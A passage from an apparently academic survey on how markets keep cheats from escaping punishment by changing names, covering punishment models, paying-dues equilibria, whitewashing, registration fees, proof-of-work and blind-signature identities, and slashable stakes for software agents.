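Clark and Kimbrough ran each version 30 times for two million steps. At the full settings, lying almost disappeared. It declined fastest in the middle caste and slowest in the lowest, where some runs still had a noticeable number of liars at the end. At half the settings, a beaten liar lost 12.5 percentage points more of its resources than an honest loser, instead of 25. The middle caste still became honest, but about a third of the highest caste went on lying, and many liars remained in the lowest. At a tenth of the settings, lying in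 the highest caste did not decline.

We cannot tell from these figures exactly how harsh punishment must be. Clark and Kimbrough scaled starting resources, the loss from fleeing, and the shares taken from honest and dishonest losers together. When all four were at a tenth of their full values, the highest caste averaged one death per run, compared with about 10,000 at full values. With so few replacements, liars would have persisted even if lying were a clear disadvantage. At half values, lying in the highest caste was still declining when the runs ended, so longer runs might have removed more of it.

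The agents need no memory because their losses carry over from one fight to the next, as a wasp's injuries do. If a beaten liar could abandon its depleted account and return with a full one, it would escape most of the punishment.

### Whether punished signals count as costly

Biologists disagree about whether to call a signal "costly" when only dishonest signallers incur a cost. Fraser describes how Maynard Smith and Harper (2003) and Searcy and Nowicki (2005) exclude such signals from the category in two influential books. They point out that honest signallers may incur no cost, and that punishment itself needs an explanation.

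Fraser replies that costly signalling depends on dishonest signals costing more than honest ones, which can happen even if honest signals cost nothing. He also argues that the need to explain punishment is no reason to exclude it from signalling costs. Biologists count the risk of attracting predators as a signalling cost, although predators, like punishers, spend energy and need a reason to attack. Penn and Számadó (2019), in *The Handicap Principle*, reject Zahavi's principle altogether and say that honesty maintained by punishment is not an example of it. Their position is compatible with Fraser's, since he separates costly signalling from the claim that honest signals must be wasteful.

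The disagreement is mostly about terminology, but Fraser's own classification usefully separates intrinsic costs, which a signaller incurs whatever others do, from imposed costs, which depend on how others react. A signaller that returns under a new name incurs the intrinsic cost again each time it displays the signal, but it may avoid an imposed cost if others no longer recognise it.

### Who pays for punishing

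As with the wasps, much of the benefit of punishing a liar goes to others, so everyone would prefer somebody else to do it. Theorists call this a second-order free-rider problem, because those who don't punish free-ride on the effort to stop cheats.

The models avoid the problem by making punishment benefit the punisher. In Enquist's game, a strong animal attacks any rival showing A because it has a good chance of winning the prize. If the prize is worth 10 and fighting takes 2 from the animal, a fight against an equally strong rival is worth 3 on average, and beating a bluffer is worth more. Clark and Kimbrough's winners keep what they take from liars. The wasps may also attack bluffers simply to gain a higher rank.

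Among people, the benefit to the punisher is often less obvious. A buyer who spends an hour documenting a fraud mainly helps later buyers. Lachmann and colleagues say that a full account of honest language would have to explain how individuals benefit from punishing liars, and they leave this to future work.

Fraser reports a partial answer from the philosopher Kim Sterelny. Punishing known liars by choosing other partners takes no more effort than people already put into choosing whom to deal with, so shunning is much easier to sustain than attacking. But shunning only takes effect later, so a liar can escape it by taking a new name.

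### Adding the option to restart

In none of these models can a punished liar return as a stranger. A simple calculation, separate from all of them, adds that possibility.

Suppose a false badge earns its bearer g more than an honest one would, and receivers detect the lie with probability p. A detected liar suffers an immediate loss N, such as an injury or a forfeited deposit. It also faces a deferred loss D, such as future sales to buyers who now avoid it. Lying does not pay if

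p(N + D) ≥ g.

Now suppose the bearer can restart under a new identity at a cost of r. Restarting cannot undo the immediate loss. The bearer can, however, choose between keeping its name and suffering D, or paying r to escape it. It will choose whichever is smaller, so the condition becomes

p(N + min(D, r)) ≥ g,

where min(D, r) is the smaller of the two amounts.

Take a false badge that earns 2 and a one-in-two chance of detection. The immediate loss is 1 and the deferred loss is 9.

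| Situation | Expected loss from lying | Gain from lying | Does lying pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restarting is impossible | 0.5 × (1 + 9) = 5 | 2 | No |
| Restarting costs 0.5 | 0.5 × (1 + 0.5) = 0.75 | 2 | Yes |
| Restarting costs 3 | 0.5 × (1 + 3) = 2 | 2 | No, it only breaks even |
| Restarting costs 0.5, but the immediate loss is 4 | 0.5 × (4 + 0.5) = 2.25 | 2 | No |

When restarting costs 0.5, harsher deferred punishment doesn't deter liars, because a liar would pay 0.5 to avoid the deferred loss even if buyers raised it from 9 to 900. Better detection isn't enough either, since a liar who was always caught would still gain 2 and lose only 1.5. The market has to make restarting more expensive, take more from the liar before it can leave, or reduce what a false badge earns. Otherwise the liar makes an average profit of 1.25 on each identity and can keep starting new ones.

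Enquist's game is the special case with no deferred loss. In the earlier example, half of a bluffer's rivals are weak, and bluffing against them gives an advantage of 7, so the average gain is 3.5. The other half are strong and attack, so the immediate loss from an attack must be at least 7 to offset the average gain, which is the same threshold as before.

Mistaken punishment makes honesty harder to maintain. Suppose receivers wrongly punish one honest bearer in ten and still punish half the liars. Lying now raises a bearer's chance of punishment only from 0.1 to 0.5, so the restart cost must rise from 3 to 4 to deter it. Honest bearers would then lose an average of 0.5 each.

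The calculation assumes that a bearer cares only about average gains and losses, and that nobody connects its new name with the old one. If receivers sometimes connect the two, restarting becomes less attractive. The bearer must also suffer the immediate loss before disappearing.

### A badge copies with its bearer, but a record does not

The restart cost is the price of a new identity plus the value of whatever the bearer leaves behind with the old one. That value is zero for a badge that anyone may display, such as Agent 41's "reliable supplier" label.

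A wasp's markings are as easy to produce as a software agent's badge, but a wasp effectively cannot start over with a new identity. Its badge can therefore stay honest in conditions where an identical badge on a software agent would not.

The principal cannot copy a reputation along with the agent's files, because it is tied to one name in the market. Suppose buyers pay a seller with no record 0.25 less on each of its first twelve jobs. The principal then loses 3 in income by restarting, even if the new name is free. That loss is just enough to deter lying in the example above.

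A market can give a badge the same protection by making it depend on a record. It might award "reliable supplier" only after fifty completed jobs without a serious complaint, and remove it when a complaint succeeds. A fresh copy would need to complete fifty more jobs to earn the badge. Buyers would then rely more on the market's records than on what the seller writes in its profile.

This protection is weakest against sellers who are new or plan to leave the market soon. To deter them, buyers have to treat anyone without a record poorly enough that starting again under a new identity is unattractive. Honest newcomers have to accept the same treatment, known as dues.

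## Game theory of players who can change their names

Friedman and Resnick calculated how much a community loses by treating newcomers worse at first when players can change their names freely. They proved that no other set of rules could do much better.

### The game

In their model, a large population of players meets in random pairs, period after period. Each pair plays a prisoner's dilemma, in which both players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. A player's payoff depends on both choices:

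| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 1 | −1 |
| Player defects | 2 | 0 |

Defecting raises a player's payoff by 1 whatever the other player does, but each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. A seller who takes the money and delivers a junk file is defecting.

At the end of each period, a share α of the players leaves for reasons unrelated to the game, and the same number of new players arrive. If α is 0.1, a player stays for ten periods on average. Players don't know when they will leave.

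Players know each other only by their current names, but they can see a complete public record of the actions taken under every name. Before each period, any player can take a new name for free and pass for a newcomer.

Friedman and Resnick measure success by the average payoff per player per period, which is 1 if everyone always cooperates and 0 if everyone always defects. They look for equilibria, patterns of behaviour in which no player could do better by acting differently while the others did not change.

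### Punishing the offender, or punishing everyone

One simple rule is to defect against anyone who broke the rule in the previous period and cooperate with everyone else, including newcomers. This works well when names are fixed. A cheat gains 1 immediately, but the cheat's partner defects in the next period, so the cheat gets −1 instead of 1. If α is 0.1, the cheat has a 90% chance of still being in the game, so the expected loss is 1.8.

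The same rule fails when players can change their names freely, because a cheat can take a new name, get the friendly treatment given to newcomers, and gain the extra 1 again in every period.

Under a harsher rule, everyone defects forever once anyone has defected. A new name is then useless, because nobody is left to exploit. A player who cheats gains 1 once but loses 1 in each later period, and can expect nine such periods if α is 0.1. Full cooperation is therefore an equilibrium even when players can change names freely.

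People make mistakes, so Friedman and Resnick add a small probability ε that a player does the opposite of what they intended, for example by hitting the wrong key. Under the harsh rule, the first slip ends cooperation permanently and the average payoff falls to 0. A single malicious player could also end cooperation for the whole community for fun.

A more forgiving version punishes everyone for a limited time and then returns to cooperation. This can work in a small group where mistakes are very rare. But in a population of 10,000 where players make a mistake once in a thousand moves, about ten mistakes happen every period, so the punishment would never end. Mistakes do much less damage when names are fixed, because the community can punish only the individual offenders. At the same error rate, such a community keeps an average payoff of at least 0.998.

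### Making newcomers pay

The rule that still works when players can change names freely and sometimes make mistakes is what Friedman and Resnick call "paying your dues". Established players cooperate with each other, and so do two newcomers who meet. When an established player meets a newcomer, the newcomer cooperates but the established player sometimes defects, which gives the established player a payoff of 2 and the newcomer −1. A newcomer who accepts this counts as established from the next period.

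Anyone who breaks these rules faces defection from every partner while they keep the old name. Their best option is to take a new name and pay dues again, so the dues only have to outweigh the gain from cheating.

Suppose again that α is 0.1. A cheat gains 1 and has a 90% chance of still being in the game next period, as a newcomer. If dues are payable in that period, the cheat loses 2 when meeting an established player. When meeting another newcomer the cheat loses 1, because an established player could have collected dues from that newcomer. About 90% of players are established, so the average loss is 1.9. If q is the probability that dues are payable, cheating stops being profitable when

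0.9 × 1.9 × q = 1,

which gives a q of about 0.58. A public random signal tells the players whether dues are payable in a given period, so newcomers pay only as often as deterrence requires.

Each time an established player collects dues by defecting against a newcomer, the pair earns a total of 1 instead of 2. In any period, about 9% of players are established players facing a newcomer, and these players defect 58% of the time. The average payoff therefore falls by about 0.053, to 0.947. In general, the average payoff is 1 − α/(2 − α), ignoring small losses from mistakes.

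| Share of players replaced each period | Average stay in periods | Probability that dues are payable | Average payoff per period | Loss per player over a lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.51 | 0.995 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.58 | 0.947 | 0.53 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 0.69 | 0.889 | 0.56 |

Most cooperation survives, and the loss per player hardly depends on turnover. Communities with high turnover do worse because more of their members are newcomers at any one time.

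The burden is uneven, however. When α is 0.1, a newcomer can expect to lose 1.05 in the first period and to recover about half of that by collecting dues from later newcomers. Somebody who leaves after one period recovers nothing and has an expected payoff of about −0.05, slightly worse than staying away. In this equilibrium nobody cheats deliberately, so almost all the dues come from honest newcomers, plus a few players who slipped or lost their names by accident.

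### Why other rules do little better

Friedman and Resnick proved that if mistakes are rare but the population is so large that some happen in almost every period, no equilibrium yields appreciably more than 1 − α/(2 − α).

Established players must, on average, do sufficiently better than newcomers, or players would gain by cheating and returning under a new name. Imposing dues on newcomers only after a period in which somebody cheated would rarely spare them in a large population, because somebody slips almost every period. Making the dues depend on the number of defections doesn't help much either, because one more defection would barely change the total or the dues the cheat later faced.

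The least wasteful way to create this advantage is for established players to defect against newcomers. The newcomer loses 2, but the established player gains 1, so the community loses only 1. If two newcomers defected against each other, each would lose 1 and nobody would gain. Gradual schemes, in which newcomers play for low stakes until they build a reputation, are less efficient for the same reason.

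### Dues in markets and in the laboratory

People had adopted similar customs independently of the theory. Friedman and Resnick report that people trading cards for the game Magic expected traders with no reputation to send their cards first. On eBay, sellers might wait for a new buyer's cheque to clear but send goods to established buyers immediately.

Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues measured the disadvantage of a new name in *The value of reputation on eBay* (2006). An established dealer sold matched batches of vintage postcards under his usual name and under new ones, and buyers were willing to pay 8.1% more when he used his usual name. In a second experiment with relatively new sellers, one or two bad reviews made no difference to what buyers would pay. The model requires roughly this result, because offenders must not get better treatment by changing their names. But the main comparison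 involved one dealer and one kind of product, and some buyers may already have been loyal to the established name.

Wibral (2014), in *Identity Changes and the Efficiency of Reputation Systems*, tested free name changes in an experiment. In each of 20 rounds, a buyer received 10 units and could send any part of them to a seller. The experimenter tripled the amount sent, the seller chose how much to return, and the buyer rated the seller. In one market, sellers could erase their ratings for free and appear as new. Newcomers also joined during the session, so buyers could not tell them from sellers who had erased their ratings.

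Buyers sent less money when sellers could erase their ratings, and sellers returned a smaller share of it. Buyers were especially wary of new sellers, although sending money remained profitable on average. Some sellers kept their names and behaved well, while others cheated and changed names repeatedly. The cheats earned more than the sellers who shared more equally.

Nobody would profit from cheating in Friedman and Resnick's equilibrium. In Wibral's market, buyers' suspicion was evidently strong enough to hurt honest newcomers but too weak to deter cheats. Participants also knew when the experiment would end, so sellers had less reason to protect their names in the last rounds.

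### Players who throw away every name

Friedman and Resnick show which arrangements can last once everyone follows them, but a population could still drift away from cooperation. In *The Evolution of Cooperation under Cheap Pseudonyms*, Feldman and Chuang (2005) study this with evolutionary models, in which more successful strategies spread. The whitewashers in these models always defect and change their names after every encounter.

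They first tested tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's last move. It resists cheats when names are fixed and players are likely to meet again. In Feldman and Chuang's example, two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a defector gets 5 from a cooperator, who gets 0. Two tit-for-tat players therefore earn 3 each per round. A whitewasher, who defects and then changes names, earns 5 per round because tit-for-tat cooperates with every new name, so even a single whitewasher can invade.

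Being more cautious with strangers doesn't save tit-for-tat. Suppose its players cooperate with a stranger with probability p, and copy their partner from then on:

| Chance of cooperating with a stranger | Whitewasher's average payoff per round | Tit-for-tat player's average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 2.25 |
| 0.1 | 1.4 | 1.29 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |

Because tit-for-tat players copy each other, they repeat the outcome of their first round forever, or swap roles each round if only one of them cooperated. Their average payoff never exceeds that of the first round, and in any single round a player gets more by defecting. Whitewashers, who change their names to escape their record, lose their advantage only if everyone defects against strangers, in which case nobody ever cooperates.

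Tit-for-tat players can spread among whitewashers if they play enough of their games with each other. The share must be at least 29% when they cooperate with half of all strangers. But a whitewasher who gets into such a group would again do better than its members. Charging enough for each name would make tit-for-tat stable.

Feldman and Chuang then gave players a shared record, a public score showing whether each player helped at their last opportunity. In each round, one member of a pair can help the other, which lowers the helper's payoff by c and raises the recipient's by b. "Discriminators" help players with good scores, refuse those with bad scores, and help strangers with probability p. Whitewashers never help, and others always see them as strangers.

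If half the players start with good scores, discriminators can win only when p, the probability that they help a stranger, is below one half, and sometimes not even then. Once the whitewashers have gone, the average payoff per round is p(b − c)/2, so these discriminators get less than half of what they could get by always helping.

That is far worse than the 5% loss in Friedman and Resnick's example. Much of the difference comes from the crude score, under which a discriminator who refuses to help a stranger gets the same bad mark as a cheat. Other discriminators then refuse to help that player, and eventually only a share p of discriminators have good scores. In Friedman and Resnick's model, players who defect when the rules tell them to stay in good standing.

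The threshold of one half also depends on players' starting scores and how long they play. Feldman and Chuang note that discriminators can win with a higher p if everyone starts with a good score, and that whitewashers always win if everyone starts with a bad one. Longer play favours whitewashers. Suppose giving help lowers the helper's payoff by 1 and raises the recipient's by 3, discriminators make up 90% of the population and always know each other's scores, and they help 20% of strangers. According to Feldman and Chuang's formula, discriminators win if a generation lasts ten rounds on average but lose if it lasts a hundred. As discriminators' initial good scores fade, they help one another no more often than they help strangers. They then receive help as often as whitewashers do, but also lose payoff by giving it.

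### Thousands of names at once

In Friedman and Resnick's model, each player has only one name at a time, so a cheat has to give up a good name before going through the poor treatment given to newcomers under the next. An operator running thousands of software agents can keep a reserve of names that have already been through it.

A reserve of names doesn't by itself make cheating profitable. The operator has to replace every name used up by cheating, and if they must lose money to strangers with each replacement, the total cost rises in proportion to the number of names.

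Many real dues burden someone who runs many accounts less, per account, than someone who runs only one. If a market distrusts every account for its first 90 days, an operator can wait out the period on a thousand accounts at once. Small, tedious jobs take up an honest person's evenings, but an operator can automate them. Raising dues of this kind may drive away honest people long before it deters the operator. Friedman and Resnick recognise a version of this problem. They say that if players' payoffs differ, even the best level of dues will exclude some players and fail to stop others from cheating regularly.

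An operator might also pay dues to itself, but random matching makes this difficult. If the operator owns a tenth of the established names, its newcomers will meet one of them in only a tenth of their encounters with established players. The operator will recover half of the dues in those encounters, which saves it about 5% overall.

In most markets, however, participants choose their partners, so an operator's new agents can sell only to its established ones. At the average of nine cents per sale that Ramji and colleagues found, an operator could give a new agent a history of fifty sales by moving $4.50 between its own accounts, and would lose only the transaction fees.

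There is little reason to expect cooperation to exceed Friedman and Resnick's upper limit when cheats have more options. The conclusion that dues can bring a community close to that limit is less certain, because an operator that avoids any real loss on its new names can cheat and return much as it could without dues.

### Choosing when to leave

Players in the model also leave at random. A player who knew which period was their last could defect in it and gain 1 without being punished later, even under a fixed name. Dues they had already paid would not deter them. The principal behind a software agent can decide when to shut it down, so they can plan a final round of fraud.

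If α is 0.1 and every player cheats in their last period, a tenth of the population will be cheating at any time. That would lower the average payoff by roughly another 0.1, about twice the loss from dues. Friedman and Resnick cite a model by Tadelis in which players who can privately sell their names when they leave have a reason to keep them clean. But a buyer might want a good name to commit fraud.

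In the model by Gatta and colleagues, the agent chooses when to take customers' money and restart. A better reputation brings the agent more business, which increases both the amount it can steal and what it would lose by cheating.

In a simplified case where reputation changes very slowly and the agent has no deposit to lose, the balance depends on a simple comparison. Let θ be the share of entrusted money that the agent could steal, f its fee as a share of that money, and β the weight it gives to income one period later. Temptation grows with reputation if

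θ > f/(1 − β),

where the right-hand side is the value of all present and future fees on each unit of business. Suppose the agent could steal 70% and earns a 6% fee. If β is 0.9, the fees are worth 0.6 per unit, less than the 0.7 it could steal, so a better reputation makes fraud more tempting. If β is 0.95, the fees are worth 1.2, and a better reputation makes fraud less tempting.

The payoffs in Friedman and Resnick's model never grow, so dues that deter one act of cheating also deter the next. In a market where customers trust established agents with larger sums, dues just large enough to deter cheating on a nine-cent job would do little to protect a customer who later hands the same agent a thousand dollars.

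### Missing and false records

Friedman and Resnick assume a complete and accurate public history, mainly to simplify the analysis. They note that eBay users hesitated to leave bad reviews because they feared retaliation.

If the record misses some defections, dues have to rise. When α is 0.1, one period of dues is enough only if the record captures at least 58% of defections. If it captures only half, the probability that dues are payable would have to be 1.17, which is impossible, so newcomers would have to pay dues for more than one period.

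False praise is a problem too. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) found that coordinated reviewers could mass-produce feedback on a public registry of AI agents. Readers may therefore learn little from such a registry about how the agents behaved.

If a market averages an agent's ratings, even an accurate bad review may not matter much to an agent with a long history. Gatta and colleagues find that cheating is generally more tempting when the agent can keep much of its old record than when it has to start again with none. A market can reduce the temptation by making a serious offence cancel the benefit of earlier good reviews.

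Players can cooperate even when there is no record of how they treated earlier partners. Berker and Conitzer (2024), in *Computing Optimal Equilibria in Repeated Games with Restarts*, study anonymous players who can leave a partner at any time and start again with somebody who knows nothing about them. The best equilibria begin with a "hazing" period, in which both partners accept low payoffs before cooperating fully. In one example, two partners get 4 each in the first round, 5 in the second and 8 in every round after that. Once they have reached 8, a player can get 14 by defecting, a gain of 6. The partner then leaves, and the defector has to start again with somebody else, getting 4 and 5 in the next two rounds instead of 8 and 8, a loss of 7.

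Honest players go through this hazing with every new partner, whereas an established player in Friedman and Resnick's model keeps a good reputation when a partner cheats. The hazing may also be unequal. *Beyond Symmetry in Repeated Games with Restarts* (Fleischmann, Fragkia and Berker, 2025) gives an example in which minimizing total hazing requires one partner to sacrifice more than the other, even though the game treats them identically.

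Berker and Conitzer suggest that their model is especially relevant to AI agents such as trading bots, which may be able to hide their identities more easily than people can. They do not consider players who use several names at once. Still, an operator with many names would gain nothing by fabricating histories if its partners ignore them, and it would have to go through the hazing separately with each partner it hoped to cheat. Hazing is therefore harder to evade than dues based on a public record, but it is practical only for partners who expect to deal with each other many times.

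## Charging for an identity: fees, deposits and one-per-person names

An operator with many agents can pay dues to itself, but not a registration fee that goes to somebody else. A fee also lets others trust newcomers from the first day, because a cheat has to pay again to return as a newcomer.

### How large the fee must be

Feldman and Chuang worked out the smallest fee that protects tit-for-tat players from whitewashers. Let T be the payoff from defecting against a cooperator, R the payoff to each player when both cooperate, w the probability of another round, and C the fee for a name.

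A whitewasher buys a new name for every round and defects under it, earning T − C each time. Two tit-for-tat players earn R each per round and pay C only once. The game lasts 1/(1 − w) rounds on average, so tit-for-tat does better if

R/(1 − w) − C > (T − C)/(1 − w),

which simplifies to

C > (T − R)/w.

If T is 5, R is 3 and w is 0.9, the fee must exceed about 2.2. That is slightly more than the 2 a cheat gains by defecting, because one time in ten the game ends before the cheat needs another name. At a fee of 2, a whitewasher expects a total of 30 and a tit-for-tat player 28. At a fee of 2.5, those totals are 25 and 27.5.

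Once a whitewasher has defected, its tit-for-tat partner defects too, and the whitewasher earns only 1 per round until it buys another name. A new name brings 5 − C instead, so the whitewasher does best to change its name every round if C is below 4 and to keep the same name if C is above 4. This comparison is the same in every round, so changing names only every few rounds to save on fees never beats the better of these two options.

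If the fee is between 2.2 and 4, a player set on cheating would still keep buying new names, but would earn less than an honest player. At a fee of 3, a whitewasher who changes names every round expects to earn 20, a player who always defects under one name expects 11, and a tit-for-tat player expects 27.

The threshold assumes that partners notice every defection. If buyers notice only half of a seller's frauds, the seller needs a new name about half as often, so the fee has to be roughly twice as large.

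### Rich and poor players

Unlike dues, which waste some of what newcomers give up, a fee only transfers money. Friedman and Resnick consider sharing each period's fees among the previous period's players, so that an honest player gets back, on average, about what it paid. But the payments would encourage people to stay after losing interest, and anyone who expected to leave early would still lose money. An operator with many names would also collect a share for each, and so recover part of its fees.

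If the fees go to a charity or to the company running the market, a different problem appears. Friedman and Resnick suppose that losing one unit of money matters a hundred times as much to a poor player as to a wealthy one. Taking part is worth 10 to a player who stays for the average ten periods. Cheating once gains 1, and the cheat has a 90% chance of having to pay the fee again. These assumptions imply the following limits:

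| | Smallest fee that deters cheating | Largest fee worth paying to take part |
|---|---|---|
| Poor player | 1.1 | 10 |
| Wealthy player | 111 | 1,000 |

Any fee that deters wealthy players therefore shuts out poor ones. At a fee of 10, which a poor player would just be willing to pay, a wealthy cheat gains 1 each time and loses the equivalent of only 0.09. *TwoStepDemocracy* (2026), which describes a prototype of a decentralised voting system, acknowledges that its registration fee has the same weakness, since a wealthy attacker can still open several accounts. It also leaves open where the money should go, though it suggests storage costs or public projects.

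The example assumes that cheats gain something other than money, such as the pleasure of disrupting a forum. When the gain is money, wealth matters less. A fraud that brings in $1 and then requires a $2 name loses money however rich the cheat is. In a market for AI agents, the bigger difficulty may be that some operators can steal far more than others under each name. Unequal gains cause the same trouble for fees as for dues. Wealth still matters when an operator is willing to lose money to ruin a competitor or swing a vote.

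### Fees paid in computing time

Some systems require a computation for each new name instead of a fee, so they need no payment system. Usually this is proof of work, in which a computer has to solve a puzzle by making a huge number of guesses. Many processors can guess at once, so the time it takes depends heavily on the hardware. Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Identity Creation*, estimate that a high-end graphics card guesses about 3,500 times as fast as one ordinary processor core, and a bitcoin-mining machine about 65 million times as fast.

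In Friedman and Resnick's example, no fee worked even with a hundredfold difference in wealth. If the difference were 3,500-fold, the fee would have to be about 3,900 to deter the player with the graphics card, and ordinary players would still pay no more than 10. In practice the gap is smaller than the difference in speed, because the card and its electricity cost money.

Maleki and colleagues propose a fairer kind of work, a long chain of calculations in which each step needs the result of the one before. Extra processors cannot speed up a single chain. The fastest ordinary processor is only two to eight times as fast as the slower machines they used for comparison, and they assume that a specialised chip might be 28 times as fast. With an eightfold difference, a fee of about 9 would work in Friedman and Resnick's example, because it would deter the fastest player and the slowest would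 accept a fee of up to 10. With a 28-fold difference, again no fee works.

Maleki and colleagues designed this work to limit Sybil attacks, and they require it after registration as well as at registration. They point out that a one-off price K for a name kept for T periods comes to only K/T per period. A $10 name costs less than three cents a day over a year, so a patient operator can accumulate a large collection. The same arithmetic helps against whitewashing, because an honest member spreads one fee over many years, while a cheat has to pay again after each punishment.

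Their scheme therefore requires new work for every name in every period, by a deadline that all names share. The calculation starts from the name's own key and a random number published at the start of the period, so an operator can neither do the work in advance nor use one result for several names. In their tests, one processor core kept 79,867 names active in a two-second window when each name required only a signed message, but could keep only one active when each required the full chain of calculations.

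An attacker with 1,000 cores would control an estimated 41% of active names in a system with 10,000 honest participants. With ordinary guessing puzzles, ten graphics cards would be enough to control 78%.

Requiring processor time for each name limits how many names an operator can use at once but hardly affects whitewashing. The processor time costs less than a cent per name per month, and an operator that abandons a punished name can use the same processor for the next one.

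Honest participants also have to do the work when nobody is attacking, which *Bankrupting Sybil Despite Churn* (2020) describes as a significant drawback. *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (2020) sets out a common argument that proof of work cannot protect anything valuable. Attackers will spend up to the value of the target, and honest participants must spend a comparable amount. Because attackers can choose when to strike, honest participants must keep spending at that level, and their total soon exceeds what the target is worth.

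The design in Gupta, Saia and Young's *Resource-Competitive Sybil Defenses* (2019) partly avoids this problem. When the attack is large, honest participants' work grows roughly with the square root of the attacker's, so if the attacker does a hundred times as much work, honest participants do only about ten times as much.

### A name that nobody can buy twice

Friedman and Resnick prefer once-in-a-lifetime identifiers, which an intermediary issues to each person at most once for a particular community. People can still join under ordinary names, but members refuse to cooperate with anyone who does, so everyone has a reason to use a once-in-a-lifetime identifier. A punished member cannot return as a trusted newcomer, so the community needs neither dues nor a fee large enough to deter cheats. Wealthy players have no advantage because the intermediary won't sell them a second identifier.

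The intermediary has to know who is applying, but it doesn't have to know which name the applicant will use. Friedman and Resnick achieve this with a blind signature, which they explain using an envelope and carbon paper. Suppose the applicant is called Ana:

1. Ana writes her new name on a letter, seals it in an envelope with a sheet of carbon paper, and signs the outside with her real name.
2. The intermediary checks her signature and makes sure that she has not already applied for a name in this community.
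3. The intermediary signs the outside of the sealed envelope, and the carbon paper copies its signature onto the letter.
4. Ana opens the envelope and shows the community the signed letter, which does not carry her real name.

In the electronic version, the new name is a public key. Ana keeps the matching private key and uses it to sign her messages, so nobody else can use her name. In place of the envelope, she hides the public key by multiplying it by a number derived from a random number.

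In a toy example, every calculation keeps only the remainder after division by 33. The intermediary signs a number by raising it to the seventh power, and anyone can check a signature by cubing it. Ana wants a signature on the number 5. She picks 2 at random, cubes it to get 8, and multiplies 5 by 8 to get 40, which leaves 7. The intermediary sees only the 7, signs it and returns 28. Ana divides by 2 and gets 14. Cubing 14 gives 2,744, which leaves 5, so 14 is a valid signature on 5, a number the intermediary never saw. Real systems use numbers with hundreds of digits.

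The intermediary might still guess who Ana is if her new name appears just after she applies, so Friedman and Resnick suggest that applicants wait a random time before using their names. A cheat could get several names by using other people's real identities, though the two expect most people to be very reluctant to lend theirs.

A name that covers every online auction makes a bad reputation harder to escape, but it also lets customers connect businesses that a seller may want to keep separate, such as sex toys and children's toys. Competing intermediaries would have to share lists of applicants to stop anyone from getting two names, so Friedman and Resnick propose auctioning the role of issuing names to a single provider and auditing that provider regularly.

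The system depends on someone being able to tell whether two applicants are different people. Ford and Strauss (2008), in *An Offline Foundation for Online Accountable Pseudonyms*, argue that online abuse usually results from disposable identities, not from anonymity. They reject phone numbers and credit cards as proof because some people have several and others have none. They propose local gatherings, held on the same day each year, where everyone who attends receives a certificate and a hand stamp that takes a few days to wear off. The stamp prevents anyone from collecting a second certificate, and each certificate gives its holder one pseudonym on every participating website.

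Ford and Strauss roughly estimate the cost from that of elections, at about $1 to $3 per person in developed countries. However, a website could exclude an offender only until the next year's gathering, and dishonest organisers could issue themselves extra certificates. Ford (2020) warns in *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* that other ways of checking identity, such as ID checks, biometrics and trust networks, can expose people to exclusion, identity theft and coercion.

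Limiting each person to one name does not limit the software agents that person runs. *Toward Web 4.0* suggests that agents, which can be copied, might need another basis for a unique identity, such as a deposit.

### A deposit that grows with trust

The market returns an agent's deposit, or stake, unless somebody establishes misconduct. If that happens, the market "slashes" the stake, taking some or all of the money. In *Tempting the Agent*, Gatta and colleagues calculate how large the stake must be to deter an agent that can steal from its customers and start again.

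In one model, reputation is a form of capital, scored from 0 to 1 on both its level, F, and the depth of the record behind it, M. These scores determine v(F, M), the volume of business customers entrust to an agent. In the numerical examples, v is the square root of F × M. An agent with perfect ratings but a depth of only 0.04 gets a volume of 0.2, while one with equally good ratings and a depth of 0.64 gets 0.8. An agent that restarts gets 0.01.

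When the agent's volume rises from 0.2 to 0.8, the amount it can steal and the fee income it stands to lose both quadruple.

The simplest version of the calculation uses these quantities:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| θ | Share of the entrusted volume that the agent can steal |
| f | Fee for honest work, as a share of volume |
| κR | Fixed cost of restarting |
| κS | Stake, as a share of volume |
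| a | Cost of tying up one unit of stake for a period, such as lost interest |
| v(1,1) | Volume entrusted to an agent with the best and deepest possible reputation |

Stealing brings in (θ − κS)v − κR, because the agent loses its stake and has to restart. Honest work brings in (f − aκS)v before the cost of effort. At the largest possible volume, the two are equal when

κS = [θ − f − κR/v(1,1)]/(1 − a).

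Suppose θ is 0.5, f is 0.05, κR is 0.05, v(1,1) is 1 and a is 0.02. The stake must then be 0.40/0.98, or about 41% of volume. If customers entrust the agent with $100, its stake is $40.82. If it steals, it takes $50 but loses the stake and spends $5 on restarting, which leaves $4.18. If it works honestly, it earns a $5 fee and gives up 82 cents by tying up the stake, which also leaves $4.18.

An agent entrusted with only $10 could steal $5, but restarting would still cost $5, so the agent would need no stake. A fixed restart cost can be enough for small jobs, but a stake becomes necessary as customers trust the agent with more money.

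The simple formula ignores future income. A thief loses most of its future business, so the formula may greatly overstate the required stake. It gives a stake of about 61% when θ is 0.7, f is 0.06, κR is 0.05 and a is 0.03. Gatta and colleagues also give a formula that includes future income for reputations that change very slowly. If the agent values income one period later at 90% of income now, that formula gives only about 8%. The simple formula also leaves out the effort of honest work, which makes honesty less profitable, and this omission makes it understate the required stake.

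Gatta and colleagues then solved the full model numerically on a grid of 300 levels and 300 depths of reputation. With slowly changing reputations and the values just given, theft was profitable in some reputation states when there was no stake, but in none once the stake was large enough. They tried stakes of up to 30%. In their wider set of examples, larger stakes and greater patience generally narrowed the range of reputations at which theft was profitable. The formula for slow-moving reputations was accurate when each period's results made up 0.1% of the agent's new reputation, but became steadily less accurate as that share rose to 20%.

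Stakes work less well when the agent could earn a lot with the money elsewhere. In examples where the agent valued next period's income at 95% of today's, a larger stake made a good reputation a stronger deterrent if tying up the money cost 2.5% per period. At 7.5%, a larger stake weakened the deterrent because it reduced the profit from honest work too much. Gatta and colleagues suggest paying interest on stakes to reduce this cost.

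A stake can also lower the quality of honest work. It makes extra business less profitable, so the agent has less reason to attract customers by doing a good job. Gatta and colleagues prove that, among agents that never steal, a larger stake never increases effort and may reduce it. They therefore recommend the smallest stake that prevents theft. They assumed their values for theft, fees and patience, so the percentages show how the parts of the calculation interact but can't be used to set the stake in a real market.

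### Deciding who loses a deposit

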